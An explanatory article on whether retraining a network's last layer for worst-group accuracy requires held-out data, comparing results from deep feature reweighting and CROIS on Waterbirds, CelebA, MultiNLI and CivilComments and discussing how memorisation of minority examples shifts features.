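# Is a held-out dataset needed to retrain a network's last layer for worst-group accuracy?

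## Worst-group accuracy and retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining can improve neural networks that classify well on average but badly on certain small groups of examples. The engineer trains a network in the usual way, then replaces only its final layer with a newly trained one. That layer is a linear classifier, so retraining it is quick, and doing so can undo much of the harm caused by a misleading pattern in the training data. The open question is whether the engineer has to hold out data for the new layer or can reuse examples that the rest of the network has already trained on.

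Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts all of a network's weights to minimise the average loss on the training set. A network can reach a low average loss while relying on shortcuts. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. Signs of disease in the lungs are the core feature, because they determine the label. The token is a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

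### Groups and benchmark datasets

Much of the research uses the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so the background is a strong but imperfect predictor of the label.

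A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, which gives Waterbirds four groups. Its 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The minority groups are those in which the bird and background don't match. The group ratio is the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples, here about 0.05. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the same four counts to the groups in a different order, mistakenly labelling the 56 images as landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues identify them as waterbirds on land, which matches the group-by-group counts in Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

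A classifier that looked at nothing but the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in both minority groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups:

worst-group accuracy of f = min over groups g of Pr( f predicts y correctly, given that (x, y) belongs to g ).

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds until it converged, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) conclude, as is usual in this literature, that such a network uses the background to classify most images and has memorised the exceptions. Memorising a training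 example here means fitting it through details peculiar to it, which don't help the network classify new examples from the same group.

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the skewed training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because skewed sets of that size would have held too few minority images to estimate accuracy reliably. To keep average accuracy comparable, they weight the test accuracy of each of the four groups by that group's share of the training set.

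Three other datasets recur:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, 162,770 of them for training. The label is blond or not blond, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. Of the 206,175 training pairs only 1,521 combine entailment with a negation, the smallest of six groups.
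- CivilComments contains online comments, toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity.

Worst-group scores on CivilComments are not comparable across all papers, because papers define its groups in two ways. One version crosses the toxicity label with each of eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion). This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The other version merges the identities into a single attribute, mentioned or not, and has four groups. The choice changes which comments determine the score. Nguyen and colleagues use 16 groups, and their smallest, toxic comments that mention another religion, has 1,045 training comments. The smallest of the four merged groups, toxic comments that mention no identity, has 12,731. Kirichenko and colleagues state that they report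 the worst of the 16 groups, but their illustration of the dataset shows four, and Hill and colleagues list them among the users of the merged version.

Even on a single dataset with agreed group definitions, baseline worst-group accuracy varies with how the network is trained. On Waterbirds, standard training reaches 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 69.8% in Nguyen and colleagues' and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues', so a method's gain is best judged against the baseline in the same paper.

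### A linear layer on top of features

A network of the kind used in these experiments computes

f(x) = W h(x) + b.

The feature extractor h is every layer except the last. Its output h(x) is a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50, called the features or representation of the input x. In the last layer, W has one row of weights per class and b has one constant per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score in Wh(x) + b. Standard training fits h, W and b together. Last-layer retraining freezes h and fits W and b again from scratch, which amounts to logistic regression with h(x) as the input variables.

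Suppose some directions in the feature space of a Waterbirds network respond to the bird and others to the background. Standard training puts weight on both because both lower the average loss. A new W that put almost no weight on the background directions would classify a waterbird on land correctly with no change to h. But if h carried no usable information about the bird, no W could help. The method therefore assumes that the features are good for the task, which Nguyen and colleagues define as meaning that some linear classifier on the inputs to the last layer performs well on it.

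Kirichenko and colleagues tested the premise on Waterbirds by removing the background. They trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet photos, on several versions of the training set and measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against uniform grey.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background match in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
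| Match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network from the fully correlated set had never trained on a bird against the wrong background, so in its training data the background predicted the label perfectly. It still recognised birds on grey nearly as well as a network trained only on such images. (With the background gone, the groups differ only in the type of bird, so the right-hand column gives the accuracy on the harder class.) The result also holds with the roles reversed. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, removing the birds from the images raised worst-group accuracy from 77.4% to 93.1% and from 36.1% to 92.7%.

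A Waterbirds network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in the last layer, changing that layer's weights can reduce one without reducing the other.

Kirichenko and colleagues concede that removing a cue from the input is not a conclusive test, since a network may also use an empty region as evidence. As a more direct check, they fit a logistic regression to the features of unaltered images to see whether it recovered the core feature. The images were composites with an easy spurious picture in the top half and a harder core picture in the bottom half. When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, the regression came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the core picture alone. The failures occurred when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much harder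 than the spurious one.

### Deep feature reweighting

That check, turned into a method, is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It runs as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the training set by standard training. This stage uses no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the feature extractor.
3. Pass a second, usually much smaller dataset, the reweighting set, through the feature extractor and save the features. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the reweighting set and dividing by its standard deviation.
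4. Draw a group-balanced subset: keep every example of the smallest group and pick the same number at random from each of the others.
5. On that subset, fit a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty. With z for the standardised features, this means choosing W and b to minimise Σ loss(W z + b, y) + λ‖W‖₁, where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
6. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

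The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. On Waterbirds, the validation set yields a balanced subset of only 532 images (133 from each group) for 2,048 features, so the data alone leave W badly underdetermined. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by about five points on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. They chose its strength λ by fitting on half of the validation set and scoring on the other half, then refitted on the whole set. Averaging fits from several balanced subsets uses majority-group examples that any single subset leaves out. On CelebA, one fit reached 85% accuracy on the worst group, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

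Deep feature reweighting changes the weights on features. Example reweighting is a different technique that multiplies the loss of chosen examples or groups by a weight during training. Group-balanced data also differs from class-balanced data, which has equal numbers of examples from each label but not necessarily from each group within a label. For example, a class-balanced sample of Waterbirds can still show nearly all its waterbirds on water.

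The reweighting set can be a subset of the training set or a separate dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues tried both and got higher worst-group accuracy with the separate one.

### What a held-out set changes

Examples used to train the feature extractor are seen data, and examples kept out of its training form a held-out split, whether they come from a ready-made validation set or a slice of the training set. The strict question is whether a last layer fitted on held-out examples reaches higher worst-group accuracy than one fitted in the same way, on the same feature extractor, to the same number of seen examples with the same group composition. Replacing a training set with a validation set does not by itself answer this question, because the swap can change the number of examples and their group composition as well as whether they were seen.

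One reason to use held-out images is that standard training has already adjusted h to fit the seen images, so the features of a seen waterbird on land may differ systematically from those of a new one. Held-out images avoid this problem. As Kirichenko and colleagues argue, if the held-out and test examples of a group come from the same distribution, and h was trained on neither, their features have the same distribution too.

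The held-out set can also differ from the training set in group balance. On Waterbirds, a random sample of the training set has a group ratio of about 0.05, while in the validation set the minority groups are as large as the majority groups with the same label. Retraining on that validation set without rebalancing it therefore provides both unseen data and better balance. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of last-layer retraining to the balance. DFR removes this difference from the comparison because it subsamples either source until the groups are equal in size.

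However, subsampling does not equalise the number of minority examples, which rises on some datasets and falls on others. The table gives Hill and colleagues' counts for the smallest training group in each dataset, using the merged version of CivilComments.

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
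| CelebA | blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | entailment with negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| CivilComments | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |

The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many examples of the smallest group as the training set, so if DFR scores better with validation data, the extra examples might be part of the reason. On CelebA, the validation set has less than a seventh as many examples of the smallest group as the training set, so extra examples could not explain a better score there. CelebA is therefore the more informative comparison, but its test set has only 180 blond men, so each photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

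Holding out part of the training set also leaves fewer examples for training the feature extractor, so it changes h as well as the data for the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues varied the held-out share and found that leaving more examples for the feature extractor generally raised average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy followed no such simple pattern, because it depends on both the quality of the features and the number of minority examples left for the last layer. Small datasets run short of examples soonest. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land, and when Nguyen and colleagues held out a twentieth, they could not draw any minority examples for retraining.

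Using an existing validation set means no training data has to be held out, but engineers already need that set to choose settings such as λ, so the same examples must serve both purposes. Balancing by group also requires someone to record each example's spurious attribute, and Hill and colleagues point out that the groups are often unknown in advance or hard to annotate. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every competing method tunes its settings on group-labelled data anyway, and that anyone who has such data should also train on it. If the labels must be bought, holding data out can even lower the cost. DFR on the Waterbirds validation set needs group labels for 1,199 images, while DFR on seen data needs them for the 4,795 training images and any images used for tuning.

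## Retraining on seen data compared with held-out data

A year before DFR, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, retrained a network's last layer on data the network had already seen. They wanted to know whether overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples, are a bad choice when rare groups matter. Earlier results had suggested they might be. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), standard training left a worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and of about 44% on Waterbirds, and changing the model's size hardly helped. With example reweighting, models too small to fit every training example did much better, with errors of 25.6% and 26.6% respectively. One could conclude from these results that both the network and the training method had to change.

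Menon and colleagues kept the large network and the standard training, and looked for the fault inside the trained network. They plotted its features with t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keeps similar points together. The groups formed reasonably distinct clusters, so the features still carried the information needed to tell them apart. The network's output scores also differed between groups by a consistent shift. They proposed two corrections, both of which leave the feature extractor alone:

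- Retrain the classifier on the frozen features, for example after discarding part of the dominant groups. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the data for this step as a subset of the training set, which makes it last-layer retraining on seen data.
- Keep the old classifier and move its decision threshold. If s(x) is the network's score for "waterbird" and the usual rule predicts a waterbird when s(x) > 0, the new rule predicts one when s(x) > t(a(x)), where a(x) is the background and each background has its own threshold t.

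If a model scores waterbirds on land too low, a lower threshold for land images would let it classify many of them correctly. Using this threshold requires the background of every test image, whereas retraining the last layer requires group labels only during fitting. Menon and colleagues add that the thresholds can come from a validation set, so even this early work did not rely on seen data alone.

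They found the corrections competitive with methods that change the training, and found that a larger network could have a lower worst-group error once corrected. The published abstract limits the claim to "certain settings". In a bolder version on Google's research site, Menon calls the bias "easily corrected". The result shows that retraining on seen data can help, but not whether unseen data would help more. A follow-up, *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness*, suggests why that question matters. It compared several robust training methods, found that they learn practically identical representations, and concluded that the distribution of the data used for the correction matters most.

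### Two direct comparisons

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the missing comparison between seen and held-out data. They trained one kind of feature extractor on the full training set, then used DFR to fit the last layer on group-balanced subsets of either that training set or the validation set. Based on the results, they judged Menon's reuse of training data suboptimal.

Nguyen and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion with a method called Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits (CROIS). They set aside part of the training set (30% in the version compared here), trained the feature extractor on the rest, and fitted the last layer on the part set aside. As a control, they ran "naive" retraining, which trains the last layer on the same data as the extractor. They reserved the standard validation set for choosing the best model.

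The two papers fit the last layer differently. DFR uses logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty. CROIS uses group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. In the average loss of standard training, a group with 56 members barely counts. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over W, b the maximum over groups g of L_g(W, b),

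where L_g is the average loss over the training examples of group g. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to one, and alternates between two steps. It multiplies each q_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights, so that groups with a high loss gain influence. Then it adjusts the model to reduce Σ q_g L_g. As one group improves, the weight moves to whichever group is now worst. Group DRO can train an entire network this way, but CROIS applies it only to the last layer.

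The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs where the papers report one. The last column is this ratio:

share of gain = (seen − standard training) / (held-out − standard training).

A value of 100% would mean that seen data did as well as held-out data, and 0% that retraining on them achieved nothing.

| Method and dataset | Standard training | Last layer on seen data | Last layer on held-out data | Share of gain |
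|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, Waterbirds | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 85% |
| DFR, CelebA | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 82% |
| DFR, MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 0.6 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 64% |
| DFR, CivilComments | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 58.0 ± 1.3 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 17% |
| CROIS, Waterbirds | 69.8 | 75.2 | 89.6 ± 1.2 | 27% |
| CROIS, CelebA | 44.4 | 69.2 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 54% |
| CROIS, MultiNLI | 66.0 | 67.9 | 77.9 ± 0.2 | 16% |
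| CROIS, CivilComments | 63.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 ± 1.5 | 81% |

In all eight rows, retraining on seen data beat standard training, and retraining on held-out data beat both. In the DFR rows, the difference between seen and held-out data is at least about three times the combined standard deviation of the two scores, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. The naive CROIS scores have no error bars. This hardly matters on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, where held-out data lead by 10 to 21 points, but on CivilComments the lead is one point, which is less than the variation in the held-out score alone.

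Retraining on seen data gives higher average accuracy than retraining on held-out data in seven of the eight comparisons, all except DFR on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the standard network in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments averages 98.1%, the seen-data version of DFR 97.0% and the validation version 94.2%. In CROIS, naive retraining averages 96.5% and the 30% split 90.8%. Some of this difference would be expected if a last layer fitted on seen data still relies on the background, which usually gives the right answer when the average weights the groups as in the training set.

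### Why the papers disagree about seen data

DFR gets most of its gain on the image datasets from seen data, but very little of its gain on CivilComments. The pattern is nearly reversed in CROIS, where seen data give only a quarter of the gain on Waterbirds but most of it on CivilComments.

Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the seen-data scores. Nguyen and colleagues also ran CROIS in a form closer to DFR, training the extractor on the full training set and the last layer on half of the validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments. Each score is within 2.7 points of DFR's when DFR retrains the last layer on validation data. When both methods use seen data instead, they differ by 15 points on Waterbirds, 11.5 on CelebA, 3.6 on MultiNLI and 9.6 on CivilComments. The two methods fit the last layer in quite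 different ways, and those differences matter much more with seen examples than with unseen ones.

One such detail is that group DRO steers by the loss. If the network has memorised its training examples, every group's loss is already close to zero, the weights q_g have no struggling group to favour, and the gradients are too small to move the last layer far. Nguyen and colleagues make this argument themselves, and the accuracies they record on the extractor's own training data fit it. On Waterbirds, an extractor trained on 70% of the data classified every one of those images correctly, including all 38 waterbirds on land. On CelebA the corresponding network got only 46.3% of its 964 blond men right. Group DRO had real errors to work on there, and naive retraining recovered twice the share of the gain that it did on Waterbirds. (Two datasets don't make a trend, and MultiNLI has no such breakdown.)

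DFR is less exposed to this problem because it discards the old last layer and fits a new one with an ℓ1 penalty. The penalty limits the size of the weights, so the fit can't drive the loss to zero just by scaling them up, and it favors the features that reduce the loss most. Nguyen and colleagues describe fine-tuning the last layer, which suggests that they start from the weights learned in standard training. If so, those weights already fit the seen Waterbirds images, and retraining on the same images would change them little.

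The penalty matters about as much as the choice of data. Without the penalty, DFR retrained on the Waterbirds validation set reaches 87.7%, less than the 90.2% it reaches when retrained on seen images with the penalty. On CelebA, retraining on validation data without the penalty gives 86.0%, still well above the 80.7% from seen data.

On held-out data, however, group DRO was the best of three methods that Nguyen and colleagues tried on the same extractor. They again used 30% of the training set for the last layer.

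| Retraining method, held-out split | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 87.1 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 56.4 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 81.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 69.1 |

On the two text datasets, reweighting and subsampling on unseen examples score lower than naive group DRO does on seen ones (67.9% and 67.6%), so the choice of fitting method can matter more than holding out data. DFR also subsamples, yet it reaches 74.7% on MultiNLI. Much of its advantage must come from either the penalty, the tuning and the averaging over ten subsets, or the larger number of minority examples in the validation set.

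#### Class weights

Kirichenko and colleagues tuned the class weights in the loss for the seen-data version of DFR, but not for the validation version. They fixed one class's weight at 1, tried values between 1 and 1,000 for the other, then swapped the classes and repeated the search. They kept the weights that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

A class weight acts much like shifting the decision threshold by the same amount for everyone. On CelebA, extra weight on "blond" makes the classifier more likely to label anyone blond, which raises accuracy on blond men even if the classifier relies on gender as much as before. This could explain part of DFR's lead over naive CROIS on seen data, since Nguyen and colleagues mostly left their settings at the defaults. It can't explain why DFR does better with held-out data than with seen data, because the seen-data version had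 the advantage of class weighting.

The extra setting seems to have had little effect on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy rose by 2.4 points, and average accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 92.0% compared with 92.1% before. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, summarise earlier results in which weighting the loss stops equalising accuracy across classes once an overparameterised model can separate the classes perfectly. The class weights may have had little effect here because the features of the seen comments were separable in this way, but this is a guess, and those results may not apply to a fit with an ℓ1 penalty.

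#### Groups on CivilComments

The two papers are also hardest to compare on CivilComments. Nguyen and colleagues retrained with groups formed from the toxicity label and a single identity, "black", and then scored the result on all 16 overlapping groups. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced their reweighting set by assigning each comment to the smallest group that contains it. The baselines differ by 7.6 points before any retraining.

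The share for CROIS is sensitive to the choice of held-out score here too, because the gain from held-out data is only 5.4 points. The share drops from 81% to 62% if the held-out score comes from half of the validation set instead (70.3%), and to 56% if it comes from holding out half of the training set (71.0%). Seen data probably recover more than half of the gain for CROIS on this dataset, but little should be concluded from the contrast with DFR's 17%.

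#### How the extractor was trained

The two studies also trained their feature extractors differently. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their image networks on randomly cropped and flipped photographs, while Nguyen and colleagues used no such augmentation. Augmentation means the network rarely gets the same pixels twice, which may make memorising harder, and its features for seen images may then be more like those for new images. That would help DFR on seen data, but neither paper tests it.

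The evidence on pretraining is better. The image networks in the main comparison started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks started from random weights.

| No pretraining | Standard training | DFR on seen data | DFR on validation data | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.9 ± 3.0 | 45.4 ± 4.1 | 53.9 ± 1.8 | 82% |
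| CelebA | 39.8 ± 2.0 | 83.4 ± 2.6 | 85.0 ± 2.1 | 96% |

Without pretraining, all the scores on Waterbirds get worse, as one might expect with under 5,000 images to learn from, but the share barely changes. On CelebA, the validation score falls by about three points while the seen-data score rises by about three, so the difference between them shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.6, less than the standard deviation of either. The loss from reusing seen data therefore depends partly on how the extractor is trained, and it can nearly vanish even with the same images and the same last-layer method.

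### Other explanations for the held-out advantage

Differences in group balance can't explain the results, at least in these experiments. Both versions of DFR retrain on group-balanced data. In CROIS, the 30% split is a random part of the training set, so it has roughly the same group imbalance as the data used for naive retraining, and both retraining methods use group DRO.

The number of minority examples is a stronger alternative explanation on Waterbirds, where a balanced subset for DFR has 532 images if it comes from the validation set and 224 if it comes from the training set. Some of the 2.7-point difference may be due to the smaller number of minority examples in the training set.

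On MultiNLI and CelebA, retraining on unseen data gives higher worst-group accuracy even though the balanced subset of seen data is larger. On MultiNLI, accuracy is 3.2 points higher with 3,678 unseen pairs than with 9,126 seen ones. On CelebA, it is 7.6 points higher with 728 unseen photographs than with 5,548 seen ones. The CelebA gap amounts to only about 14 test photographs if blond men are the worst group in both cases, but it is in the same direction as the gaps on the other datasets.

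The CROIS results remove the doubt about Waterbirds. The held-out 30% split contains just 18 waterbirds on land, while naive retraining uses at least the 38 in the other 70%, yet retraining on the split gives worst-group accuracy 14 points higher. On CelebA, the split has 423 blond men, compared with at least 964 for naive retraining, and its accuracy is 21 points higher. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the Waterbirds split down until every group was as small as the smallest, leaving about 72 images. Group DRO on those images reached 87.6%, still 12 points above naive retraining on the thousands of images the extractor had seen.

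In CROIS, the held-out version's extractor is trained on less data. If this has any effect, it should put that version at a disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing. This difference doesn't arise in DFR, where both versions use an extractor trained on the full training set.

Tuning doesn't give held-out data an advantage either. The seen-data version of DFR fits the last layer on training examples but tunes its penalty and class weights on the validation set, using group labels for both. Its scores therefore depend partly on held-out data, and an engineer with no held-out examples might do worse.

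The remaining factor is whether the extractor has already seen the examples used for retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues came close to isolating this effect. They kept the minority groups out of the extractor's training and then retrained the last layer with those same examples, which improved worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets. Part of the harm from using seen data may be avoidable. The seen-data version of DFR standardises test features using means and standard deviations from seen images. If features from seen and unseen images differ in scale, the last layer receives distorted inputs at test time. Computing these statistics from a few unseen images, which need no labels, might correct the distortion, but neither paper tested this.

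### Replications and larger models

Recent papers that revisit last-layer retraining tend to rerun it only on held-out data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% ± 1.3 for DFR on CelebA with a balanced held-out subset, close to the original 88.3%. It also proposes relaxing the exact balance of that subset when minority examples are expensive, and reports that this can preserve DFR's worst-group accuracy. The 87.5% result supports the original held-out score but gives no evidence about retraining on seen data.

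Hill and colleagues compare a network whose last layer trains on a held-out fifth of the data with a network that trains on all of it in the standard way. This tests whether the fifth is more useful for training the last layer separately than for ordinary training, but not whether the last layer could have been retrained just as well on examples the network had already seen.

The direct comparisons used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, an early pretrained language model, for text, both of which are small by current standards. For a larger image model, the closest evidence is Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and fitted one last layer on the original photographs and another on composites that put objects against random backgrounds. With ResNet-50, the share of predictions that stayed the same when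 the background changed was 87.5% for the layer fitted on the originals and 92.4% for the layer fitted on the composites. A vision transformer first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection showed a similar improvement. But the objects in both sets of pictures came from ImageNet, on which the networks had already trained, so the experiment did not test whether retraining on unseen objects helps.

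## How overfitting changes the features of seen examples

The usual explanation for the weaker results from seen data is that training changed the features of those examples. This explanation builds on Kirichenko and colleagues' argument that a group's held-out and test examples have the same feature distribution because the extractor h trained on neither.

This reasoning fails if h has trained on the retraining images. Each retraining image then affects its own features both as the input to h and through its influence on h's weights, while a test image affects its features only as the input. The two sets of features can therefore have different distributions even when the images come from the same distribution. In that case, the engineer fits the last layer on one feature distribution and tests it on another.

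Suppose, as an extreme case, that training gave h one output that equals 1 for the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set and 0 for every other image. A last layer fitted on the seen images could classify that whole group correctly by putting weight on this output. But the output would be 0 for every new waterbird on land, so it would not help classify them. A last layer fitted on held-out images could not use the output to tell them apart, because it would be 0 for all of them, and would have to use features of the bird instead.

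The argument shows that a shift can occur, but not how large it is, and it appears to apply to every group. The claim that minority groups are affected most depends on a separate explanation of how networks fit rare exceptions.

### Why networks memorise minority examples

That account goes back to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A network large enough to classify every training example correctly can do so in many ways. On Waterbirds, it could rely on the bird and memorise the images where the bird is hard to recognise, or rely on the background and memorise the 240 images where the background doesn't match the bird. The paper's hypothesis is that training favours whichever solution leaves fewer examples to memorise. If the majority groups are large and the spurious feature is clearer than the core feature, that solution uses the spurious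 feature.

A linear model makes this precise. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1, and its input has three parts:

- a core feature, equal to y plus a good deal of noise;
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus very little noise;
- a long list of random numbers peculiar to that example, with squared length of about σ².

Because the lists are long, those of any two examples are nearly orthogonal. The classifier can add a multiple of one example's list to its weights and change the score of that example while leaving all other scores almost untouched. In this model, memorising an example means giving its list a large multiple. Among all weight vectors w that classify every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1, training picks the one with the smallest squared length ‖w‖². For n training examples, n_min of them in minority groups, and positive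 constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, the two strategies compare as follows:

some solution that ignores the core feature has ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ n_min / σ²

every solution that ignores the spurious feature has ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ n / σ²

A model that uses the spurious feature fails on the n_min examples that are exceptions to the spurious correlation. A model that uses the core feature fails on some fraction of all n examples, because their core feature is too noisy to trust, and the number of these failures grows with n. When n_min is much smaller than n, the model therefore relies on the spurious feature.

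The model also shows why the classifier looks accurate on seen data. Suppose the weight on the spurious feature pushes a minority example's score towards the wrong label by s. For a seen example to reach a margin of 1, the memorised list must contribute 1 + s, since −s + (1 + s) = 1. A new example from the same group has a different list, which contributes almost nothing, so its margin is about −s and the classifier gets it wrong.

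The accompanying theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a large enough model, and below one quarter for a reweighted model without features it can use to memorise examples. The theorem assumes a majority share of at least 2,000 in 2,001, far more lopsided than in Waterbirds. Simulations with a majority share of 90% showed a milder effect, with a worst-group error of about 55% for very large models and 28.5% for the best small one. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did better than the small ones.

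If this account is right, discarding majority examples should make a model less likely to rely on the spurious feature, because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise. As predicted, larger models had lower worst-group error on group-balanced subsets of CelebA and Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with example reweighting.

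In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the order in which a network learns. In their account, a network can rely on the spurious feature even if the core feature would fit every example, because it learns the spurious feature faster. They trained a classifier on artificial data in which the spurious attribute matched the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature. Without example-specific noise, the classifier first learned the spurious feature, then shifted its weight to the core feature to fit the exceptions, and it did well on new minority examples. With example-specific noise, it memorised the exceptions instead. The training loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed the classifier towards the core feature.

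On this view, a spurious correlation does the most harm when the network also memorises training examples. Bayat and colleagues prove this for a limiting case where the classifier gets every training example right but, on new inputs, predicts the spurious attribute with a probability approaching 1. Accuracy on minority groups would then be near zero. Ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds reach 60% to 75% accuracy on their worst group, so they must also learn something about the bird.

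### Measuring memorisation

Memorisation can be measured one example at a time. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, use a definition due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman:

mem(x, y) = Pr(the network classifies x correctly after training with x) − Pr(it classifies x correctly after training without x).

The score is close to 1 for an example that the network gets right only if it has trained on that example. Computing the score exactly would require training at least one new network per training example. Lukasik and colleagues instead estimated it by training 400 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing, for each example x, the networks that had trained on x with those that had not.

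Bayat and colleagues estimated a similar memorisation score on Waterbirds, using the probability assigned to the correct label and a faster approximation. After standard training, the minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups. They then trained networks with a new method, memorisation-aware training. For each training image, it takes the class probabilities predicted by an auxiliary network that never trained on that image, recalibrates them, and adds their logarithms to the main network's class scores before computing the loss. The loss is already low where the auxiliary prediction is right, so the main network learns mainly from images where that prediction is wrong, as it tends to be for minority images. Memorisation scores fell overall and became similar across groups, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. This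 supports the link between memorisation and poor worst-group accuracy, but the method retrains the whole network, so the gain could come from better features, a better last layer or both.

Larger networks do not always memorise more on average, so they may not always suffer more from reuse of their training data. Lukasik and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average memorisation score rose with depth up to a 20-layer network and then fell slightly. By that point the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, but their accuracy on images left out of training was still improving with depth. On ImageNet, where even the larger networks did not fit all the training images, the average kept rising. As networks grew, the scores also bunched towards 0 and 1, and some examples, particularly ambiguous or mislabelled ones,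 became more memorised. Whether minority examples like those in Waterbirds follow the average or become more memorised, as these examples did, is an open question.

### Memorisation inside the feature extractor

None of this yet shows that overfitting changes the features. In both linear models the features are the inputs, and the memorising happens in the classifier's weights. It also happens there in the Waterbirds experiment in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, which passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network and then random projections, and trained only a logistic regression on the result. The regression fitted every training image and still failed on new minority images, although the feature extractor had never been trained on Waterbirds.

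The feature-shift argument holds only if at least some of the memorisation is in h, the layers before the last. If a network memorised only in its last layer, discarding that layer would discard the memorisation, and seen images would be as good for retraining as unseen ones.

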